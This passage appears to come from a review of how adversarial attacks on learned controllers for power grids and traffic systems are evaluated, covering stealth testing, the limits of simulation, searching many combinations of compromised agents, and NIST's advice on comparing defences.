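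Claims of stealth also need to be tested against the alarms that operators use. Without such tests, nobody can estimate how long an attack would continue before someone stopped it, and the total damage depends on that. Chen and colleagues kept their changes small to escape bad-data detection, the standard check on grid measurements, but small changes can still be detected. Broda-Milian went further and ran actual detectors, though these were general statistical tests rather than a plant's own alarms. NIST adds that detecting adversarial inputs is, in general, as hard as classifying them correctly.

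Simulation results alone can't establish how a real plant would respond to an attack, which is the most important thing to know. The 1% bound applies only to the simulator. A real plant has worn valves, delayed packets and operators who intervene, any of which could make an attack weaker or stronger, and testers can't attack a working power grid to measure the difference. Hardware-in-the-loop testing narrows the gap. The liquid-mixing testbed with its industrial controller showed that adversarial tests on real equipment are possible, but such tests remain rare and small.

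Exhaustive testing is impractical for large teams. An attacker who can compromise any three of the 67 speed-sign controllers on Interstate 24 has 47,905 groups to choose from, and testing each group for 300 episodes would require more than 14 million episodes. A learned attacker can search for the worst group, but the result then depends on how good the search is. Operators of large systems therefore can't yet get a reliable figure for the worst combination of compromised agents, which they would need to decide which devices to protect first.

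Unknown attacks are harder to evaluate because a test can only include known methods. Standen and colleagues report that adversarial training makes learning agents robust only against the specific attack used. Evaluators can partly address this by keeping one family of attacks out of training and tuning and using it only in the final test. A team trained against gradient attacks, for example, would then face a learned attacker or a hostile teammate for the first time. A good result would be encouraging, but it would not support a general claim that the controller is "secure", because other families would remain untested.

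NIST still considers adversarial testing worthwhile despite such limits. Testing can close off many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out. But where a model could do serious harm, NIST suggests that organisations may need protective measures beyond testing.

NIST describes results in this field as "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. It recommends measuring a defence's qualities together and plotting the trade-offs. Suppose controller A scores 95 normally and 40 under attack, B scores 90 and 70, and C scores 88 and 65. B beats C on both measures, so C can be ruled out. The choice between A and B depends on how likely an attack is, and a single combined score would hide that choice.

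Such a plot gives a fair comparison only if all three controllers faced the same attackers on the same plant. Published defences usually haven't, so an operator choosing among them has to test them all again. Researchers could reduce that work by publishing their attack budgets in physical units, the results for every cell, the number of training runs, and the trained attackers, which other teams could then use to test new defences.
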